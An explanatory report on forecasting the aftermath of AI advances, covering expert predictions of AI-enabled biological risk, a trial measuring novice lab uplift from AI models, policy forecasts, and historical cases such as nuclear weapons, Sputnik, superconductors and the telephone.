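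One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If a model could do that, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.5%, five times as high. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% gives a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% gives a 14% chance.

Most respondents expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but when the researchers had models take the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Experts and superforecasters had both predicted it at least five years too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models had probably also acquired a second of the listed abilities, giving good answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

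It would be wrong to treat 1.5% as the experts' current estimate for 2028, even though a literal reading of their forecast implies it now that the condition has come true.

An expert who thought this ability was more than five years away may have pictured a much more advanced model than o3, with many other dangerous skills. The test also covers only knowledge of laboratory problems. A later laboratory trial directly examined whether a novice can do the work with a model's help. A conditional forecast can therefore mislead when its condition comes true earlier than the forecaster imagined and in a different form.

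The forecast of the epidemic risk is also almost impossible to check. An error as large as the one the experts made about the date, which was easy to discover, could stay hidden for decades. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will get Brier scores of 0.000009 and 0.000225, both nearly perfect. Even if 1.5% is correct, the average wait for an epidemic would be 67 years.

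Williams and colleagues also asked how much safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With two kinds of safeguard in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, a reduction of about nine-tenths of the added risk. The first would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models' parameters private and make it harder for users to get around the models' restrictions. The second would require the major economies to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and orders. A government can use these figures to decide whether the safeguards are worth having, but forecasting what will happen also requires estimating how likely companies and governments are to adopt them in time.

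### What the government might do

Forecasts of government action are rarer and less certain. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast. They assumed that the first such system would be developed in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they saw a 34% chance that the government would lead the project, meaning it would decide when to start and stop development and would acquire the finished system. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts averaged 40%.

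The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers asked participants to imagine an ideal forecaster who had all the available information and reasoned perfectly, then give the range they were 90% confident would contain her forecast. An interval this wide means they thought better information and reasoning could change the forecast substantially.

Participants thought the most likely form of government project was a consortium of several labs (14%), followed by a contract with a single company (9%). They gave a government laboratory and the nationalisation of a company 4% each, and legal compulsion 3%. If the government did lead the project, they gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it.

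The organisers also supplied base rates from 35 past American innovations, which varied widely depending on the comparison group. The government had led 78% of very expensive projects but only 23% of historically important AI developments. A simple statistical model that treated five such groups as equally relevant gave an estimate of 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, mostly by small amounts. Discussion did not bring their estimates much closer together or make the participants more certain.

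Their reasons suggest that the forecast depends on when the system arrives. Four participants argued that it might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Others pointed out that the elections of 2028 and 2032 could change policy. Someone who expects the system in 2027 should probably give a lower figure than someone who otherwise agrees but expects it in 2035. The definition behind the 34% also excludes a reaction that three participants thought more likely, in which the government acquires the system after a company has built it.

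Karger and colleagues asked about more ordinary policies. Their respondents estimated the chance that the United States would adopt each of six proposals, or something similar, by the end of 2026, and said whether they supported each one.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Economists' median chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year to retrain workers displaced by automation | 71.8% | 10% |
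| More generous unemployment insurance for those workers | 62.3% | 10% |
| About $120 billion a year of federal spending to speed up AI | 55.8% | 15% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| A tax on the electricity that large AI operations use | 30.5% | 6.6% |
| A guaranteed job for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 0.8% |

The figure for retraining comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters gave lower chances than economists for the other five policies, including 5% for the federal AI spending and 1% for the unemployment insurance. The public gave higher chances, including 10% for the job guarantee, which 57.1% of them supported. Because the deadline is close, these will be among the first forecasts in the survey that anyone can score. They will be a fairly easy test, since a forecaster who gave every policy a 0% chance would score perfectly if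 Congress did nothing.

The survey did not ask how likely each policy would be if AI advanced rapidly, the forecast a government preparing for a jump would most want. Many respondents wrote that rapid progress would make such policies more likely in the long run, and some thought a basic income would become inevitable. An economist could therefore put the chance of a basic income by the end of 2026 at 0.4% and still expect one after a large enough jump.

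## Forecasts of consequences checked against results

OpenAI's o3 model, whose early skill at laboratory troubleshooting had surprised forecasters, outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But nobody knew whether a beginner could turn the model's answers into successful laboratory work. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance caused by access to an AI system. A model that gives beginners no uplift is of little use to a would-be bioterrorist, however well it scores on tests.

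Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effect on biological skills, measured this uplift in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who were randomly divided into two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers.

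Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

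The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts from Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

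| Forecaster | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Luck is very unlikely to explain the forecasting error for the AI group. Only four of its 77 members completed the core tasks. If each had a 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 1 in 280. The forecast for the other group was much better. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of its 76 members would succeed about 9% of the time.

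The evidence that forecasters were wrong about the direction of the effect is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' forecasts implied a ratio close to 1.4, although they were the furthest off on the success rates themselves. In percentage points, however, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6, which rules out the 15-point gain implied by the overall median forecasts.

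Overestimating the chance of success at each of three tasks by a factor of 1.7 is enough to overestimate the chance of completing all three by a factor of five. A 27% chance of completing all three means an average chance of about 65% per task, given success at the earlier ones, while a 5.2% chance means an average of about 37%. The trial's designers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn the skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the designers had expected.

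In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the results for single tasks were somewhat more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% of people successfully grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and 18% produced the virus, compared with 12%. But only 16% assembled DNA, compared with 18%. So few people completed all three tasks that one or two chance successes could change the main result. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with success rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

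Superforecasters did better than the virologists, but the tests found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing a firm conclusion from one noisy result. Every group would have done better on the AI arm if it had assumed that AI would make no difference and repeated its forecast for the internet arm. Forecasters had expected models to reach the test score later than they did, and then expected too much of the models that reached it, so correcting the first mistake by expecting everything sooner would have made the second one worse.

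### From the laboratory to an epidemic

The same respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, close to the figure in the earlier survey of biological risk. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

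This seemingly small change may be reasonable even after such a large surprise, because the trial covered only one route to an outbreak, in which a beginner uses AI to do laboratory work. The 0.3% also included accidents at professional laboratories and attacks by trained scientists. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%. Their accuracy on the trial does not make their outbreak forecasts more trustworthy, since nobody has shown that skill at one carries over to the other.

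Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how their forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial in 2026 went differently. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Respondents therefore expect a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to increase the risk of an outbreak only about twofold. A government would need this predicted relationship to turn a trial result into a policy, but there have been too few outbreaks of this size to check it.

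After the trial, respondents agreed with one another much more. They expected a repeat in 2026 to find a 7% success rate with AI, and the middle half of their forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within that range. If everyone's true chance of success were 7%, luck alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points either way. Part of the agreement probably came from respondents seeing one another's forecasts, and it is weak evidence of how accurate those forecasts will be.

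### Whether newer models change the result

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest thing is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the original trial by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. They compared participants' conversations with the models to the participants' laboratory notebooks.

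They concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse. The original analysis recorded 56 people in that group as having asked for the right pieces of DNA, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41%, about double what the original figures implied. Much of the trouble came from wrong advice on a step that participants could have done entirely on a computer, whereas the original figures had made a lack of manual skill seem to be the main obstacle.

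Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Roughly, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If the same proportion of them, one third, had also completed the other core tasks, the overall success rate would have been about 11%, which respondents did not expect until 2030. This estimate is on the high side, because people who followed bad advice may also have been worse at laboratory work.

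Studies without laboratory work have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment 4.7-fold. AISI also says that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no comparison with people who lacked one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

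Not every written exercise finds a large effect. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an Amazon model and others using only public tools. They confirmed material uplift only in the radiological plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave beginners material help with a biological weapon, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

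Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is a developer's judgment, made with some uncertainty, rather than the result of a trial like Active Site's. Still, together with the reanalysis, it makes the 7% forecast for 2026 look low. The 2025 trial shows that forecasters overestimated how much that summer's models could help beginners, but it does not show that forecasters will always overestimate uplift.

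Companies release new models faster than a trial can produce results. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. The forecasts were useful partly because they were recorded before the results, so nobody could claim afterwards that a null result had been obvious.

### Forecasts made during the pandemic

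During the COVID-19 pandemic, Hutcherson and colleagues ran a broader test, using forecasts that people made after the shock had begun. In spring 2020 they asked 717 scientists and 394 other Americans whether a range of social and psychological measures would go up or down, then compared the answers with data from six months and a year later. They reported the study in 2023 in *On the accuracy, media representation, and public perception of psychological scientists' judgments of societal change*.

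On average, the scientists did no better than chance or the general public. Those who considered themselves experts on a topic were no more accurate on it. Their errors were in predicting the wrong direction of change, which is worse for a planner than misjudging its size, because a government that prepares for a rise in something that then falls may do harm as well as waste money.

Six months into the pandemic, the researchers asked people what had already changed. Scientists' answers were still no more accurate than chance. Perhaps many of the changes were too small to notice, which would have made their direction close to random. The first accounts of how an AI jump has changed society may be equally unreliable, even when they come from people living through the change.

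*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) describes two forecasting tournaments for social scientists. Teams received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and made monthly forecasts for the next year. The first tournament drew 86 teams. Six months later, 120 teams took part in the second, in which earlier participants could revise their forecasts using new data.

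The researchers compared the teams with three simple statistical models. One used the historical average, another added random changes to the latest value, and the third extended the trend in a straight line. On average, the social scientists did no better than these models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The more accurate teams tended to use simple models, rely on past data, include several disciplines and have expertise in the subject. The finding about expertise differs from Hutcherson's, perhaps because specialists with the data and time to build a model can use their knowledge in ways that a quick judgment does not allow.

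The two studies show that knowing a huge shock had begun was not enough to predict which attitudes and feelings it would change. The pandemic may still have had important social effects. Forecasts that little would change were hard to beat, as they were for most questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risks.

Forecasts of the disease itself were more successful. From April 2020, more than 90 research groups sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate predictor of weekly deaths, and that two-thirds of the 27 individual models assessed beat a simple baseline.

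Deaths were easier to forecast than social attitudes, partly because most people who will die next week have already caught the disease, so recent cases help predict deaths. The groups also got new data every week and could correct their forecasts. But errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. After an AI jump, this week's downloads of an open-weight model might similarly help predict next week's, but they would be much less useful for predicting downloads in six months.

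Over longer periods even specialists were too confident. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey that asked 140 British experts in April 2020 to forecast four figures for the pandemic's toll by the end of the year. For each figure, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Three of the four ranges should have been right, but on average only 1.8 were. The experts knew that the toll would rise but badly underestimated how far. The public did even worse, so expertise helped here, although it had not helped in forecasting the direction of social change.

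### A shock with a known date

In May 2016 the UK Treasury published *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU*, which forecast the effects over the following two years if the country voted to leave the European Union. The date of the referendum, 23 June, was already public. The government was campaigning to remain, so the document was a political argument as well as a forecast.

It predicted an immediate shock and a recession of about a year. After two years, it expected output to be 3.6% lower than after a vote to remain in its milder scenario, and 6% lower in its severe scenario. These were causal forecasts because they compared output under the two possible results of the vote. The table compares the milder scenario with what happened.

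| Measure | Treasury's forecast of the effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the pound | 12% lower | Fell by roughly a tenth |
| Annual inflation | 2.3 points higher | Rose from 0.5% in June 2016 to a peak of 3.1% in late 2017 |
| Unemployment | 520,000 higher | Fell from about 1.64 million to 1.36 million in two years |
| House prices | 10% lower | Continued to rise |
| Output | 3.6% lower, with a recession | No recession, but slower growth than in comparable countries |

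The forecasts for the pound and inflation were quite good. Currency traders reacted within hours, and economists had seen a weaker pound raise import prices many times. The Treasury was much worse at forecasting the decisions of households and employers, who mostly kept spending and hiring.

The growth figures alone cannot show whether the Treasury was wrong about output, because the economy might have grown faster after a vote to remain. In *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* (2019), Born, Müller and colleagues estimated how the UK would have grown without the vote to leave. They combined data from other countries into a substitute for the UK that had closely matched its growth before the referendum, then measured how far the UK fell behind it. By the end of 2018, the gap was 1.7% to 2.5% of output.

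On this estimate, the Treasury got the direction of the effect right but overestimated its size by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, even though the economy had had an extra six months to fall behind. Its largest error was in speed, since the damage built up gradually and the predicted recession never came. Many voters would reasonably have judged the forecast by the recession and decided it was wrong, while an economist looking only at the long-run gap might have judged it too generously.

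The Treasury also assumed that the government would give formal notice of leaving immediately, but notice came nine months later. It left out any response by the Bank of England, which cut its interest rate in August 2016 and resumed buying bonds. The delay and the Bank's actions probably softened the shock, but they are unlikely to explain the whole error on jobs. For the vote to have raised unemployment by 520,000, unemployment would have had to fall by about 800,000, or nearly half, in the two years after a vote to remain.

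## What was predicted after earlier technology shocks

The Treasury correctly predicted the direction of Brexit's effect on output but not its speed. Forecasters have made similar mistakes about new technologies, and some of those cases are old enough to show effects that took decades to appear. Some record survives of what people expected from nuclear weapons, Sputnik, high-temperature superconductors and the telephone after learning of them.

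### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb surprised almost everyone outside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built it. Five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory warned the government that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). They predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten years to draw level if the Americans kept working hard.

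The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. This fits the first forecast well if overcoming the lead means building a bomb. The second forecast is harder to judge because the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs within about ten years, but the United States then had more than ten times as many warheads and led in numbers until the late 1970s.

The scientists reasoned that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and that a country with a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to lack large uranium deposits. They were less accurate about how the race would start. McDougall recounts in *The Heavens and the Earth* that a Soviet laboratory had been working on a bomb since late 1942, largely because Soviet leaders knew about German and American research. Hiroshima made this existing work far more urgent.

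Their technical forecasts were much worse. They thought that in ten years a bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test reached roughly that force five weeks later, and in 1954 the United States tested a bomb about 750 times as powerful. They knew the technology as well as anyone, but they forecast a rival's response better than the technology itself, as we would expect if the claim about aftermaths is right.

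Their predictions about how people would respond to the bomb were less accurate. They doubted that Americans who understood its effects would support using it on cities. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved, though few of them can have known much about the effects. They also thought that fear of retaliation would not prevent a surprise attack, and that the only apparent protection in an arms race was to scatter the country's industry and city populations. The United States never did this on anything like the scale they had in mind, and no nuclear attack has come. Officials ignored the report in 1945, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) describes it as prescient about the dangers of proliferation, which seems fair on that subject.

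American intelligence analysts tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their predictions.

| Date of estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
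| 24 August 1949 | Same as July 1948 |
| **Result** | **29 August 1949** |

The analysts became more precise and less accurate. British intelligence, with a forecast of January 1951, was also late, but by much less.

Both relied on the belief that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium, which the Americans took from pre-war geological surveys. But from late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. That was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that this implied a large programme, but decided that it could not be that large because the Soviet Union did not have the ore.

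American analysts would have predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb more accurately with a much cruder method, which was to assume that the Soviets would match the American pace. In June 1947 they calculated when a bomb would follow at that pace, assuming that the Soviets had only a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The result was January 1950, only four months after the actual date, but the analysts treated it as the earliest possible date. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and the bomb came 32 months later, almost exactly as long as it had taken the Americans.

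Steury thinks that American experience was a poor guide, because the Soviets had help from spies and captured German scientists and knew that a bomb would work. Those advantages were real, but they apparently only offset the Soviets' disadvantages. A forecast based on the American case alone was still more accurate than the forecasts analysts made by adjusting it.

### How many countries would build the bomb

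After 1949, forecasters usually overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. In February 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have them within ten years. The next month, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were seven by the end of 1975, and there are nine today. The seven include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has weapons, and India, which had tested one device by then.

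People often cite Kennedy's 1963 forecast of nuclear proliferation as a failure, but he had included the words "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground, and in 1968 countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The forecast can't be scored fairly, because it applied only if such efforts failed, which arguably never happened, and the warning may have helped to prevent what it described.

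The errors in forecasts made after these agreements are harder to excuse. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviews six decades of forecasts and finds them far too pessimistic overall, with independent experts more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton named 24 countries that might join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1995. Only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the potential and incentives to build them, and only the same two did.

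Yusuf also points out that every country that built a bomb had been on the lists of suspects, although forecasters got the timing wrong. Their success in naming the countries is less impressive because the lists were so long, and a forecaster who names 24 countries will probably include the next one to build a bomb.

Early forecasts went wrong partly because forecasters looked mainly at whether a country could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether it wanted one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had so far resisted the temptation. His claim fit the three or four cases so far but predicted the next 20 very badly. McNamara did rate motives. Among the eight countries on his list, he considered China's motive the strongest, with Israel's and Egypt's tied for second. Only China and Israel built weapons within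 the decade, so his ratings, though imperfect, narrowed the list far more than industrial statistics could have.

It was still hard to predict when a country would first test a bomb, even when it clearly wanted one. In 1960 American analysts expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964. Two years later they thought it might come several years after 1963, because Soviet help had slowed and China seemed to be having technical trouble. China tested a bomb in October 1964, so the first estimate was more accurate than the revision, as it had been for the Soviet Union.

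The experts' forecasts may also have been less independent than they appeared. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American experts and policymakers shared one view of nuclear history, which limited the kinds of change they could imagine. If so, ten studies that all predicted rapid proliferation provided much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would have.

### Sputnik

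The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. The American public had not expected the Soviets to be first, but SCMP's *When the Soviets sent Sputnik into space in 1957* reports that papers the CIA released 60 years later show US intelligence agencies were not caught off guard. The United States had announced its own satellite plans in 1955. In September 1956 the US Army's rocket team, under Wernher von Braun, had a rocket that needed only a working top stage to reach orbit, but his superiors ordered him to make sure the top stage was a dummy.

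Jimmy Lipp also forecast the reaction to Sputnik, more than ten years in advance. He had contributed to a satellite feasibility study that Project RAND, later the RAND Corporation, completed in May 1946. Nine months after that, he wrote that the first nation to achieve something significant in space would be acknowledged as the world's leader in military and scientific technique. He asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" in the United States if another country turned out to have launched a satellite first. RAND's page introducing the study, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), includes the passage.

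Lipp forecast what would follow a satellite launch without needing to know its date, and his is one of the few conditional forecasts of this kind whose condition came true. Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported a severe blow to American prestige and worry among allies about the military balance.

Sources differ on how quickly the public became alarmed. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* describes a calm public at first. *Newsweek* found "massive indifference" in Boston, and the alarm began only after 3 November, when the much heavier Sputnik 2 carried a dog into orbit. But American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* describes growing public alarm within days of the first launch, and Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* notes that people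 were sceptical when Eisenhower said on 9 October that the satellite did not worry him. Both accounts could be true of different people, so anyone scoring a forecast of "public alarm within a month" would have to decide whose alarm counted.

The government's response is easier to date.

| Response | Date | Days after Sputnik 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Braun gets permission to launch a satellite | 8 November 1957 | 35 |
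| Explorer 1, the first American satellite, reaches orbit | 31 January 1958 | 119 |
| The Pentagon sets up ARPA, an agency for advanced research | 7 February 1958 | 126 |
| Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, with close to $1 billion over four years | 2 September 1958 | 333 |
| NASA opens | 1 October 1958 | 362 |

On the night Sputnik 1 launched, von Braun angrily told the incoming defense secretary at a cocktail party that he could launch a satellite in 60 days. The forecast was fairly accurate. He took 84 days from the day he got permission, and could move that fast because his rocket already existed. The navy's competing rocket, which had official priority, exploded on the launch pad in December. A rival can respond very quickly when it has been holding back something similar.

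Nobody seems to have forecast the rest of the table. Lipp foresaw an emotional reaction, but predicting a civilian space agency and federal student loans from it would have been a large further step. Some officials did not attempt a forecast. CIA's *RAND Report*, a declassified comment on the satellite proposals, disclaims any ability to evaluate the psychological effects and leaves them to others. It recommends further study but advises against starting the project.

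A better-informed forecaster might have guessed that the new agency would be civilian. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Eisenhower saw the scientific satellite programme as a way to keep weapons out of space. The education law was harder to predict, because a forecaster would have had to know which stalled proposals a crisis might revive. Supporters of federal aid had been trying for years to get a bill through Congress, and Sputnik gave them an argument that worked.

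Another RAND analyst, Paul Kecskemeti, studied the opposite case in October 1950. He expected an American satellite with cameras to alarm the Soviet leadership, which might protest or threaten countries that hosted American bases. He suggested first launching a harmless experimental satellite that stayed over the equator, to establish a right to fly over other countries in space. Kecskemeti had identified the right legal question, but it was the Soviet Union that established the principle, when its satellite flew over the United States and the United States did not protest.

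In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence expected it to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961. According to Yusuf, it had four. Analysts knew from the launch that the Soviets had a powerful enough rocket, but could infer little from it about how many missiles the Soviets would build. They corrected the estimate in 1961 with evidence from American spy satellites, but by then the supposed "missile gap" had already helped justify a large American build-up.

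### High-temperature superconductors

The error in timing was even larger for superconductors. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but until 1986 every known one had to be kept within about 23 degrees of absolute zero, usually with expensive liquid helium. That year, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM found a ceramic that worked at around 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Early in 1987, groups led by Paul Chu and Maw-Kuen Wu reached 93 kelvin with a related material, so cheap liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin, was now cold enough. At the average pace since 1911, that rise of about 70 degrees, from 23 to 93 kelvin, would have taken more than 200 years.

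Scientists and governments reacted quickly. On 18 March 1987 physicists packed a meeting in New York that lasted until after three in the morning. In July President Reagan announced an 11-point plan to help American companies turn the discovery into products, partly from fear that Japan would do so first. Japanese companies and their government had a joint research centre by January 1988. Bednorz and Müller received the Nobel Prize within two years of their discovery.

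The press and some scientists expected high-temperature superconductors to bring power lines that lost no energy, levitating trains, smaller and cheaper medical scanners, and much faster computers. Many expected at least some of these within about ten years. But the new materials were brittle, and current passed poorly from one crystal grain to the next, so manufacturers took many years to learn to make long, flexible wires. A 600-metre cable began carrying power on Long Island in 2008, and a one-kilometre cable opened in the German city of Essen in 2014, but such cables are still rare. Most hospital scanners use older superconductors, and the best-known levitating train, in Shanghai, uses ordinary electromagnets.

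Demand for high-temperature superconductors has grown recently because of fusion, a use that got less attention in 1987. In 2021 MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems used them to build a powerful magnet for a fusion reactor. The discovery may turn out to be as important as the optimists predicted, but 40 or 50 years later than they expected.

Temperature had been the obvious obstacle to using superconductors for 75 years, so when materials that worked at higher temperatures were found, people wrongly assumed that no major obstacles remained. The new materials were an improvement only in temperature, and a useful power cable also has to be strong, flexible, long and cheap. Someone forecasting what follows a jump in AI could make the same mistake by assuming that the ability that just improved was the only thing limiting AI's use.

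### The telephone

Researchers have systematically collected and checked early forecasts for only one of the four technologies, the telephone. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, and his students went through predictions made from 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, up to the Second World War. Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) compares these predictions with what the telephone did, subject by subject, including the growth of the network, the shape of cities and crime.

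The second half of the comparison, working out what had happened, was often harder. To judge a forecast about cities, Pool first had to decide how the telephone had changed them, which is more difficult than counting telephones. He concluded that it had made cities both denser and more spread out. It made skyscrapers practical, because without it the messengers running between offices would have filled the lifts, but it also helped businesses and families move to the suburbs. Forecasts of denser cities and of more scattered ones could both be defended as right.

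In Pool's view, the forecasters who did best, including Bell, combined technical knowledge with an analysis of the market. In an 1878 letter to British investors, Bell described a network in which a central office would connect homes, shops and factories, and further lines would connect the cities. At the time, most telephones came in pairs joined by a single wire, and some people thought they would be used mainly for listening to concerts.

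Understanding a technology was not enough to predict how people would use it. William Preece, the British Post Office's leading electrical expert, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. He considered the market, but assumed that people would use the telephone only for what messengers already did.

Bell's letter was right about the telephone network but gave no timetable, and the network took decades to build. Callers could not telephone from New York to Chicago until 1892 or from coast to coast until 1915, and fewer than half of American households had a telephone before the end of the Second World War. In 1878 the magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon of parents in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon on a large screen, about 130 years before such video calls became common.

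The best record in Pool's study may partly reflect the forecasters' power to make their predictions come true. Apart from Bell, his most successful forecasters included Theodore Vail, who ran the telephone company AT&T, and John Carty, its chief engineer. When Vail predicted that one system would connect everybody, he was describing his business plan, and he controlled much of the money and equipment needed to carry it out. An outsider with the same knowledge might have forecast less well. Carty did much worse when he predicted something outside the company's control, that a worldwide telephone system would help to join all peoples in one brotherhood.

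### Direction, speed and kind of aftermath

The table compares the main forecasts. "Right" in the third column means only that things moved the way the forecaster expected.

| Forecast | Kind of aftermath | Direction | Speed or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues: rivals overcome the US lead in three or four years | Rival's response | Right | About right |
| US analysts: first Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953 | Rival's response | Right | Nearly four years too late |
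| US analysts: up to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 | Rival's response | Right | Four missiles |
| McNamara: eight more nuclear powers in ten years | Diffusion | Right | Two |
| Press in 1987: superconducting power lines | Diffusion | Right | At least ten years too early |
| Bell: a network joining homes and cities | Diffusion | Right | No date given |
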